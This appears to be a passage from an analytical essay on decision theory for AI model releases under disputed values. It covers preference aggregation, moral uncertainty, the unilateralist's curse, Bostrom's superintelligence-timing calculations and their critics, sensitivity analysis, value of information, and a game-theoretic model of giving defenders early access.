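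Economists have tried weakening the theory's assumptions. Mongin and Pivato report that the conflict remains even if the independence axiom is replaced by the much weaker rule that an option is better if its result is better whatever happens. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility result to more flexible kinds of group preference.

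Many of them have concluded that the Pareto principle is the assumption to give up, at least in cases like this one. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls such agreements spurious because people reach the same preference for conflicting reasons. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political example. Some voters want an amendment to pass and others want it to fail, and both sides think that more than two-thirds of the electorate agrees with them. Everyone therefore supports requiring a two-thirds majority for amendments, but at least one side is wrong about how the vote will turn out.

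The agreement between A and B is similarly fragile. If they compared their evidence and settled on A's probabilities, B's expected utility would fall from +7 to −9. An analyst who finds that everybody supports a release should therefore ask them why. One argument for still letting A and B go ahead is that we let people with opposite opinions bet against each other. But bettors risk their own money, whereas a model release also affects people who have not agreed to it.

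### Sharing evidence

In 2004 Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that unanimity should count only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to the possible results. Under this rule, the analyst no longer has to follow the preferences of A and B and can average both beliefs and values without contradiction.

Mongin and Pivato show that this condition can still endorse a bad decision when people have private information. Suppose a model has exactly one of three faults. There is a 49% chance that the fault is in its filters, a 49% chance that it is in its memory, and a 2% chance that it is a hidden backdoor. Only the backdoor would make release disastrous. One testing team rules out the memory and another rules out the filters, so each team now puts the chance of a backdoor at about 4%. If L is 10, both teams favour release, and because they agree on the 4%, their unanimity counts under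 the condition, even though their two findings together prove that the model has a backdoor.

Averaging the teams' probabilities does not help, since the average of 4% and 4% is 4%. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) recommends an ordinary average for values but a geometric one for beliefs, which multiplies the probabilities, takes a root and rescales the results to add up to 1. In this example, the geometric method correctly gives a backdoor a probability of 1. But if anyone gives a disaster a probability of exactly zero, the group's probability is also zero. It would be safer for the teams to show each other their findings.

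However, shared evidence does not always remove the problem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians who accept the same range of probabilities but support a policy for opposite reasons. The paper proposes deferring to unanimous agreement only on choices where people's values do not conflict. That would help with a purely technical choice between two safeguards, but not with the hardest release decisions, which are about conflicting values.

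### Treating values as uncertain

A regulator who listens to both evaluators may not know which of them is right about L. She could treat this as she treats uncertainty about facts and give each view a credence, meaning a degree of belief. Philosophers call this kind of doubt moral uncertainty. Suppose she has 90% credence that L is 100 and 10% credence that it is 10,000. Then:

Mean L = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090

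Expected utility of release at p = 0.001 is 1 − 0.001 × 1,091 = about −0.09

She should withhold the model, although she is 90% confident in a view that favours releasing it, because much more is at stake if the less likely view is correct. With these numbers, she should withhold it whenever her credence in the view that L is 10,000 is above about 9%. If that view put L at 1 million instead, a credence of 0.1% would be enough. If it held that no chance of disaster is acceptable, any credence above zero would be enough.

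Some people accept this as ordinary caution, like buying insurance against an unlikely fire. Others think it gives too much power to whoever holds the most extreme view.

A more technical objection is that the calculation assumes the two views share a scale. It gives a harmless release a value of 1 under both views, and the disaster a value of −100 under one and −10,000 under the other. The regulator could instead give the disaster a value of −1 under both. A harmless release is then worth 0.01 under the first view and 0.0001 under the second, with a mean of 0.00901. The ratio of harm to benefit becomes 1/0.00901, or about 111, so she should release the model, even though her credences and the two evaluators' preferences haven't changed.

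The right calculation depends on why the evaluators disagree. If they value a harmless release equally but one thinks a disaster would be far worse than the other does, 1,090 is the better figure. If they agree about the disaster but one sees little benefit in the release, 111 is better. But if one evaluator cares about total welfare and the other about consent, they may have no common unit. Scaling both views to run from 0 to 1 would favour release here, but it is open to the same objection as scaling Ann's and Bob's utilities.

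The regulator could avoid comparing scales by following the view she finds most likely. She would then release the model, even if the other view predicted a loss a thousand times larger. The result also depends on how she divides up the views. If she splits her 90% evenly between ten slightly different values of L near 100, each has a credence of only 9%, and the view that L is 10,000 becomes the most likely, at 10%.

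### A parliament of moral views

In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested an alternative that he and his colleague Toby Ord had been developing. The decision maker imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be correct. The delegates bargain and then vote. In the release example, 90 delegates represent the view that L is 100, and 10 represent the view that L is 10,000.

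If the delegates voted immediately, the 90 in favor of release would win and the developer would release the model. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning were proportional to its votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This gives the majority a reason to bargain for the minority's votes.

The delegates have plenty of room to bargain, for example over the delayed release with extra safeguards. For the 90 delegates, the delay lowers the score only from 0.899 to 0.895, while for the other 10 it raises the score from about −9.0 to +0.40. The minority might offer to support the majority on another question in return for the delay. Each side only needs to compare options on its own scale, as real negotiators can, so nobody has to decide how to convert one view's units into the other's.

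But the parliament is only a thought experiment, and its results depend on details that are hard to settle. If there are no other questions on the agenda, the minority has little to offer in a bargain. The delegates may reach a different bargain if someone adds an option or changes the order of votes. The method also may not suit disagreements between people. An evaluator who thinks L is 10,000 does not think her own values have a 10% chance of being right, and may object if a regulator treats them that way. If the seats instead reflected how many people held each view, the parliament would be much closer to ordinary politics, including the problem of deciding who gets to vote.

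### When any developer can release alone

All of these methods assume that the group makes one decision. In practice, several developers may have similar models, and any developer can release its own without the others' approval.

Suppose five developers all want to do what is best for everyone, and that releasing this kind of model would be harmful. Each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging the release to be good. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one of them releases the model. With ten developers, it would be 89%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. The outcome depends on whichever developer most overestimates the value of release, so the problem can arise even when no one is selfish or especially careless.

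The same thing happens when the developers agree about the risk and differ only in their values. If p is 0.001 and their values of L are 100, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000, four will withhold their models and the one with L = 100 will release. The average of their values does not affect the result. If that developer makes its weights downloadable, the others cannot undo its decision.

The 67% figure depends on the errors being independent. Developers that rely on the same safety tests tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors always coincided, the chance of a wrongful release would stay at 20%. The curse also works in reverse if every developer or regulator has a veto. Five regulators who each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good release will block it 67% of the time.

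Bostrom and his colleagues argue that people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. A developer can do this by treating its rivals' restraint as evidence against releasing. Suppose a release was equally likely to be good or bad before anyone looked into it, and each developer has an independent 80% chance of judging correctly in either case. If one judges it good and four judge it bad, the odds are 64 to 1 that it is bad.

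The developers could also agree to release only if at least three of the five judged it good. The chance of a wrongful release would then fall from 67% to about 6%. To achieve the same result separately, each would have to cut its own chance of error from 20% to about 1.2%. But a vote works only if the outvoted developers respect the result, and a developer that expects its release to do a great deal of good may see the agreement as an obstacle.

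## How far do disputed values move the answer when human survival is at stake?

Some people expect advanced AI to do so much good that even a large risk of human extinction could be worth taking. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines this trade-off with a detailed calculation of when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He takes a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist, for future work.

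About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Launching superintelligence is a much bigger step than releasing one more model, but a release that brings superintelligence closer involves the same values.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's annual chance of death at about 0.07%, as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country today. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when:

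(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = about 97%

We can put this on the same scale as the release example. Success adds 1,360 years to each life and failure takes away 40, so L is 40/1,360, or about 0.03. The break-even probability, 1/(1 + L), is again about 97%. L is small because each person has only 40 years to lose and the calculation counts no one else.

If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, success would add 20 years and failure would still take away 40. L would be 2, and launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk was below 33%.

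Bostrom's general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the annual chance of death before the launch and m₁ the chance after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Life expectancy is 1 divided by the annual chance of death, so launching is better when:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise from 33% to 67% in the 60-year case and from 97.1% to 98.6% in the 1,400-year case.

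These limits assume that death is the worst that can happen. Some readers objected that a failed launch might instead leave people alive in permanent misery. If that misery were as bad for each person as losing 400 good years on top of the 40, the limit in the 1,400-year case would fall to about 76%. Bostrom points out that misaligned AI might also leave some people alive and well, which would raise the limit.

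He does not recommend launching at a 97% risk. In reply to a critic, he wrote that it could be highly misleading to say the model shows such a risk to be acceptable. The model estimates only the effect on life expectancy, and he says that even his more elaborate models do not support any particular policy on their own.

### Waiting for safer AI

A developer could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk of failure falls by a fixed fraction each year, while people continue to die of other causes. Let r be the continuous rate at which the risk falls, which is about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year. To maximise life expectancy, the developer should launch once the risk is no higher than:

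(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, a developer should wait until the risk falls to about 19%. That takes about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

Faster safety work lowers the level of risk at which to launch, but the risk also reaches that level sooner. If the risk halves every year, a developer facing a 50% risk should wait only 3.9 years, until the risk is about 3%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the same developer should launch at once, because more people would die waiting than the extra safety would save. The wait is longest at rates between these two, when safety work is slow but still worth waiting for.

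Bostrom's model overstates near-term deaths, which makes the case for launching early look stronger than it is. He assumes an average of 40 remaining years and a constant death rate, so 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die each year. The actual figure is about 62 million, or 0.8%, because most of today's population will die later, when they are old. If we use 0.8% for deaths in the near future and keep his other assumptions, a developer whose safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year should launch immediately only if the risk is below about 6%, rather than 19%. Even someone who shares all of Bostrom's values in this model should therefore often wait longer than his tables suggest.

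### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then changes the values while keeping the facts the same. He first discounts later years of life purely because they come later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the 97% limit falls to 44%.

He also considers people who are cautious about risking their own lives, using a utility curve that flattens as lives get longer. He takes the curvature, 0.26, from studies in health economics.

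The second column of the table gives the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching, based on the same values as the other columns. Those columns give the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Yearly falls in risk are relative, so a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year is 18% after one year.

| Values | Limit for now or never | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
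|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| 3%, life twice as good after launch | 72% | no delay | 6.7 years | no delay | 27.1 years |
| 3%, life ten times as good | 94% | no delay | 4.1 years | no delay | 2.6 months |
| 3%, twice as good, cautious | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

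Values make the most difference here when safety work is slow. If an 80% risk falls by 1% a year, the best delay ranges from less than three months to 76 years, depending on the values. If a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is between 4 and 12 years for every set of values in the table.

Discounting can make the best launch date earlier or later. Impatient people want the better life sooner, but they also care relatively more about the near-term years that a failed launch would take from them. Suppose life after a successful launch is twice as good. If the risk of failure starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, the same change lengthens the best delay from 21.9 years to 31.4.

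How good life would be after the launch has only a limited effect on the decision. Even if that life were infinitely good, a developer with a 3% discount rate whose safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year should launch immediately only if the risk is below about 34%. A developer who waits can still get the benefits later, and a safer launch makes it more likely that anyone will enjoy them.

### A pause at the end

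Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can, arrives after five years in which the risk falls by 10% a year. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, before progress slows. Assuming a 3% discount rate, some caution and life that is twice as good after the launch, the best pause after AGI arrives is about four months if the risk started at 20% and 1.3 years if it started at 50%.

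If the developer could also speed up the first stage, it should often do so. In the same scenario with an original risk of 20%, the best plan is to reach AGI as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years. This plan depends on being able to pause after reaching AGI, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, work might move to less careful countries or to the military, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

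A medical breakthrough without superintelligence would also lengthen the best pause. Suppose AGI is already available with an 80% risk, and progress after the first 16 months is 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The best pause is then 6.3 years. If ordinary medicine had already cut death rates to the level superintelligence would bring, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 at a discount rate of 1.5%.

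### Old and young

Some people alive today have more to gain from an early launch than others. Suppose an 80-year-old can expect to live 8 more years and a 20-year-old 60 more, each with a constant yearly chance of death, and the risk of failure starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. If both care only about how long they will live, the 80-year-old should want to launch immediately, because their maximum acceptable risk under the formula is 54%. The 20-year-old should want to wait about 13 years, until the risk has fallen to 13%.

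Bostrom discusses prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. People who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose and more to gain from a launch, and many of them cannot wait. Giving their interests extra weight therefore usually favours launching sooner.

But this depends on who counts as worse off. An 80-year-old has had more life than a 20-year-old, so someone could argue that the young deserve priority. Bostrom rejects this argument with an example of two patients, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that lets them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for having lived less so far.

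Another view is that a life is full at about 70, and further years add little. This would considerably lengthen the best delay, because an early launch could deprive the young of a full life while adding little for people who have already had one. Bostrom replies that years after 70 seem less valuable now because they often bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

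### Counting people who do not exist yet

The impersonal view can change the answer much more. In 2003, Bostrom argued from this view that even very long delays in technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

About 170,000 people die each day, so delaying superintelligence by a year would mean about 62 million more deaths if it would have prevented all of them. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. If only existing people count, and every death counts equally, the delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 62 million/8 billion, or about 0.8 percentage points. If future people would be 1,000 times as numerous and count just as much, reducing the risk by about 0.0008 percentage points is enough.

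Bostrom has used much larger estimates of the number of future lives. *Full speed ahead!*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström, quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This implies a future of at least 10 million billion lives. Cutting the risk by even less than a millionth of a percentage point would then be enough to justify a year's delay.

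Whether counting future people favours caution depends on the options being compared. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and future people would also live 35 times as long after a successful launch, counting them multiplies the gain and the loss by the same factor, so the limit on acceptable risk stays at 97%. Counting them does favour caution when the choice is between launching now and launching later, because they would lose almost nothing from a year's delay but would never exist if the launch failed.

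In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compares the risk of launching AGI with the risks humanity faces while it waits. He finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

Suppose nuclear war and other dangers bring a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which a successful launch would remove. Launching now has a 20% risk of causing extinction, and that risk falls by 10% with each year of delay. To maximise the life expectancy of people alive today, the developer should wait eight months, according to Bostrom's formula. To maximise humanity's chance of survival, it should wait about 29 years, until the launch risk is below 1%. At today's death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die in that time. The best delay for survival also depends heavily on the yearly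 chance of extinction from other dangers, which nobody knows well. If that chance were 1%, the delay would fall to about eight years.

The release example shows the same disagreement on a smaller scale. Suppose a model's only benefit is to bring superintelligence forward by a month, saving about 5 million lives, and the disaster is extinction. L is then about 1,500 if only existing people count, and about 1.5 million if future people also count and are 1,000 times as numerous. If p is 0.001, as assumed so far, evaluators with either view would withhold the model. If p is 0.0001, only an evaluator who also counts future people would withhold it.

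### Wealth or longer lives

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) studies a related trade-off. As Bostrom summarises it, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but brings a constant risk of extinction each year. How long the AI should run depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If AI also reduces death rates, the planner should accept far more total risk.

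A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows why. AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and brings a 1% annual chance of extinction, and society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. A year of life at today's standard of living has a utility of 6, on a scale where 1% more consumption adds about 0.01. If consumption is c times today's, a year of life has a utility of 6 + ln(c) at a curvature of 1 and 7 − 1/c at a curvature of 2. The first rises without limit as c grows, while the second never reaches 7.

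Society should stop when another year of growth adds less utility than the 1% risk takes away. If the utility function has a curvature of 1, each year of growth adds about 0.1. The risk takes away that much once utility reaches 10, so society should stop after 40 years. At a curvature of 2, each year of growth adds less than the one before, so society should stop after 4.5 years.

The last two columns of the table are for a single gamble instead, and show the highest risk worth taking for unlimited wealth, first if lifespans stay the same and then if they double.

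| Curvature | Years of running the AI | Total extinction risk accepted | Limit for unlimited wealth | Limit for wealth and doubled lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.4% | 14% | 57% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4% | 8% | 54% |

At a curvature of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a modest risk, because it can raise the utility of a year of life from 6 to no more than 7. But doubling people's lifespans doubles the number of years they can enjoy, whatever the curvature. An evaluator who expects AI mainly to make people richer should therefore be much more cautious than one who expects it to cure ageing, even if both care about the same things.

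### What people want besides long lives

Häggström's main objection to Bostrom's calculation is that people care about more than their own welfare. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but he thinks its effects might roughly cancel out, because a grandmother may want to delay the launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may want to hurry it for hers. Häggström replies that this still leaves out future generations, whom he cares about. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, but he gives no survey evidence.

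A fairly small concern for future generations can change the best launch date a lot. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make human survival more likely. They could then wait about 11 years instead of eight months, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

Readers commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disagreed about how much people care about future generations. One cited climate policy and plans for storing nuclear waste for hundreds of years as evidence that people do care. Another replied that emissions keep rising, and cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked the question in its simplest form did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom thought governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to giving equal weight to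 everyone who might ever live. This seems right, but it does not show that voters would be indifferent to extinction if everyone alive got a long and happy life first.

Bostrom also told these critics that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view, or one group in a moral parliament, and that working out each part's implications separately is useful. Häggström considers this too convenient, because Bostrom published the calculation that favours speed and put off the one that might favour caution. But Häggström also distrusts the impersonal calculation, and wrote in a 2016 book that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking the claim about a millionth of a percentage point literally.

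### Killing most people to save the rest

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One critic used this to construct a deal in which 97% of people die for certain and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people have now. The deal therefore comes out ahead in the simple model, though almost everyone would find it appalling.

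The critic then argues that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse than killing 97% of people for certain, because the 3% who survive could have descendants. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the certain deaths to the gamble, and should reject the gamble if they find the certain deaths unacceptable.

Bostrom replies that killing people may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the consequences are the same. He adds that the certain deal leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives, which matters to those who care about equality of outcomes. These are good reasons to treat the two deals differently, but the model includes neither. Anyone who relies on them accepts that life expectancy alone cannot settle whether to launch.

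### Who has agreed to the risk?

Häggström also complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban and might be asking too much. But he thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He considers it paternalistic to tell people they are confused about what they want and then take the risk on their behalf.

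A commenter similarly objected that the surgery comparison gave the patient no say. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs could help. He argued that we can study how different choices would serve various interests without first settling who should decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a developer the authority to act on the result.

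A majority vote would not satisfy everyone who cares about consent. The people outvoted would still face the risk, which would violate Howard's rule against imposing large risks without consent. Some people who are now dying would say they never agreed to wait. Future people could not vote, so their interests would count only as far as present voters chose to protect them.

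## What can be decided without agreeing on values?

People who disagree about how bad a disaster would be may still agree about a release, because many values of L can lead to the same choice. Analysts look for such agreement with sensitivity analysis, in which they recompute a decision with different inputs to see which ones change the answer.

### How much can L vary?

Suppose the developer in the release example has a third option, a limited release to selected users. It brings 0.4 of the benefit of a full release and a tenth of the chance of disaster. A full release still scores 1 − p(1 + L) and withholding still scores 0, while:

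Expected utility of limited release = 0.4 − (p/10) × (0.4 + L)

At p = 0.001, full release is best if L is below about 666, limited release is best from there up to about 4,000, and withholding is best above that. Two evaluators who put L at 1,000 and 3,500 would both choose limited release, so they only need to agree that L is between about 666 and 4,000.

The original evaluators, with L = 100 and L = 10,000, still disagree, but the limited release is now the second choice of both.

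| p | Full release is best for L below about | Limited release is best for L up to about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6,666 | 40,000 |
| 0.001 | 666 | 4,000 |
| 0.01 | 66 | 400 |

The best choice depends almost entirely on p × L. Full release is best when that product is below about two thirds, and limited release is best between two thirds and 4. People can therefore disagree about both the facts and the values and still make the same choice. For example, someone with p = 0.0005 and L = 4,000 and someone with p = 0.002 and L = 1,000 both get a product of 2, and both give limited release a score of about 0.2.

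An analyst who changes only one input at a time can miss a combination that changes the decision. Suppose L is 3,000 and p is 0.001. The limited release stays ahead if only L rises, to 3,500, or if only its share of the risk rises, from 10% to 12%. If both rise, its score falls to about −0.02 and withholding is better.

Selected users can leak a model or misuse it, so the limited release's share of the risk could be more than a tenth. If it is a third, the limited release is best only for L between about 900 and 1,200. If it is 0.4 or more, the limited release is never the single best option.

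### Ruling options out

One option dominates another if it is at least as good under every set of values being considered and better under some. In the original example, the delayed release brings 0.9 of the benefit with a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster, while the limited release brings 0.4 of the benefit with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The delayed release scores higher whatever L is, so the group can rule out the limited release without discussing L. Of the remaining options, full release is best for L below about 104, and the delayed release is best from there up to about 18,000.

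This works only if people care only about benefit and disaster. A hospital under attack this week may also care a lot about getting help immediately, and the 0.9 is an average over all users.

A similar comparison is possible when the size of a disaster could vary. Suppose two sets of safeguards cost the same, but one gives a lower chance of at least 10 deaths, at least 1,000 deaths, and so on for every other number. Anyone who prefers fewer deaths should prefer that set, whether they think 1,000 deaths are 100 times as bad as 10 or a million times as bad. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance.

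If people agree on a little more, they can rank more options. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths both give an average of 10 deaths. Anyone who thinks each further death is at least as bad as the one before should find the 1% chance no worse. People whose concern fades as the numbers grow, like the participants in the flood-protection experiment, might disagree.

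More generally, an analyst can replace the single utility function with the set of all functions that someone in the group takes seriously. The group then prefers one option to another only if the first is better under every function in the set. Suppose p is 0.001. If the set runs from L = 100 to L = 10,000, no option beats another under every function, so full, limited and no release all remain possible. If the set runs only from L = 1,000 to L = 3,000, the limited release beats both alternatives under every function.

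The philosopher Isaac Levi used a stricter test, which keeps an option only if it is best under at least one function in the set. Suppose the limited release carried half the risk of a full release. Full release would be better than the limited release for L below about 1,200, and withholding would be better for L above about 800, so at least one of them would beat the limited release whatever the value of L. But neither would beat it at every value, so a group that compared the options in pairs would keep it, perhaps as a compromise, while Levi's test would remove it. The group could do better by drawing lots, with a 40% chance of full release and a 60% chance of withholding. This would give the same average benefit as the limited release with less risk.

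### Which tests are worth running?

People may also be able to agree to look for more evidence. Suppose, as before, that there is a 2% chance that the model has a dangerous capability, and a 5% chance that a full release leads to disaster if it has one. With a perfect test for the capability, both original evaluators would fully release the model only if the test found nothing, so each would have an expected utility of 0.98.

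The value of information is the amount by which a test raises the expected utility of the best decision. For the evaluator with L = 100, the perfect test raises it from 0.899 to 0.98, a gain of 0.081. For the evaluator with L = 10,000, who would otherwise withhold the model, the gain is 0.98. The test would end their disagreement about the release, but they might still disagree about whether to run it. If the delay from testing lowered expected utility by 0.1, only the evaluator with L = 10,000 would want the test.

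Some tests are better than others whatever a person's values are. The statistician David Blackwell proved when this happens, in papers published in 1951 and 1953. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three conditions that turn out to be equivalent:

- Somebody could produce the results of the worse test by adding random noise to the results of the better one.
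- Any strategy that is possible with the worse test is also possible with the better one.
- Every decision maker who maximises expected utility finds the better test at least as useful, whatever their utilities, their initial beliefs and the decision they face.

Suppose an expert review flags 90% of models that have the capability and 10% of those that don't, while a quick automated check flags 70% and 30%. The developer could imitate the quick check by tossing a coin after the expert review. On heads, it would report the expert's verdict. On tails, it would toss again to choose between "flagged" and "clear". The quick check is therefore a noisy version of the expert review, and if the two cost the same, nobody has a reason to prefer it.

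The next case adds a tripwire, a very sensitive test that flags 99% of models with the capability but also 40% of those without it. The table gives each evaluator's expected utility when the developer can choose full, limited or no release after seeing the test result.

| Test | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.899 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Quick check | 0.899 | 0.445 | 0 |
| Expert review | 0.911 | 0.784 | 0.254 |
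| Tripwire | 0.899 | 0.644 | 0.488 |

The expert review is at least as good as the quick check in every column, as the theorem implies. But neither the expert review nor the tripwire is a noisy version of the other, and the evaluators rank them differently. The evaluator with L = 10,000 prefers the tripwire because she would be confident enough to release the model fully if the tripwire didn't flag it. The evaluator with L = 100 would release the model fully even if it were flagged, so the tripwire is useless to him.

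Blackwell's ranking places one test above another only if everyone would find it at least as useful, whatever their values. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) notes that this requirement is demanding, so many pairs of tests are left unranked. The ranking also ignores what the tests cost. A developer that can afford only one evaluation may therefore need to know something about people's values before choosing which evidence to collect.

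### Worst cases and regret

Some decision rules don't use probabilities, and people sometimes hope these rules will also avoid arguments about values. Under one such rule, maximin, the decision maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of either kind of release is a disaster, valued at −L, and the worst outcome of withholding is valued at 0. So maximin favours withholding for any positive L, even if the chance of disaster is one in a trillion.

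Whether an analyst can apply maximin without knowing L depends on which outcomes the analyst counts. If withholding the model might leave the world without a cure for a pandemic, with a loss of M, maximin favours withholding only if M is smaller than L. Somebody then has to judge which catastrophe is worse.

Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each result with the best that the decision maker could have achieved. The regret of an option is the difference between the two, and the rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. For the release example, the regrets are:

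| What would happen | Full release | Limited release | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster under either release | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Disaster under full release only | L + 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Disaster under either release | L | L | 0 |

Full release has the smallest maximum regret if L is below 0.2, limited release if L is between 0.2 and 1, and withholding if L is above 1. These thresholds differ from those for expected utility, but choosing by maximum regret still requires a value for L.

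An analyst can also keep the probabilities and handle the uncertainty about L by comparing each option's regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best option. At p = 0.001, the limited release has a regret of 0.51 if L is 100 and 0.60 if L is 10,000. Withholding has a regret of 0.90 if L is 100, and full release has a regret of 9.0 if L is 10,000. The limited release therefore has the smallest maximum regret, which makes it a natural compromise.

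But the result depends on how the analyst compares the two evaluators' scales, as it did under moral uncertainty. If the evaluators are assumed to place the same value on the disaster instead of the benefit, the analyst must divide the second evaluator's regrets by 100. The maximum regret of full release then falls to 0.09, and full release wins. The choice of scale matters little for the delayed release, because it is the best option for L = 10,000 and only 0.004 short of the best for L = 100.

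### A game between a developer, defenders and attackers

A limited release can also give some people a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long a developer should let defenders use a new model for finding software flaws before attackers can get it. The paper treats the release as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond.

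The developer chooses the length of the head start. It can also release the model to everyone at once, or withhold it for all 48 weeks of the game. Each week, the defender can take one step: find a flaw, write a patch, test the patch or send it out. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has fewer steps, and can also work out how to exploit a flaw by studying the patch.

An attack on a flaw that nobody has patched does 1 unit of damage per week, and the damage shrinks as users install the patch. The defender's welfare is minus the damage, minus a small cost for each action. The developer's payoff is then:

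Payoff = defender's welfare − c × (weeks for which attackers lack the model)

c measures how bad it is to delay general release by a week. Landolt and colleagues had no public data to estimate it from, so they tried values from 0 to 0.5 and chose 0.05 because it lies in the range where the best head start is neither zero nor the full length of the game. This value implies that a week without public access to the model is as bad as a twentieth of a week of attacks on one unpatched flaw.

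Giving both sides the same better model hardly helped the defender. As the shared model improved from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the defender's welfare rose only from −13.79 to −13.22, and attacks became more frequent. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker still had its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare was −9.47.

For the release of Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks with two flaws to fix and 12 weeks with one. The 24-week head start raised the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate public release, before subtracting a delay penalty of c = 0.05 per week, or 1.2 in total. If c were above about 0.145, a 24-week head start would be worse than immediate release, although a shorter one might still be better.

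The researchers then checked how uncertainty about the models' abilities affected the result. They used a language model, GPT-5.1, to simulate five security experts and estimate how often each AI model would succeed at each step. They drew 150 sets of success rates for each of four upgrades from one model to the next. Giving the defender early access was the best option in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the upgrade.

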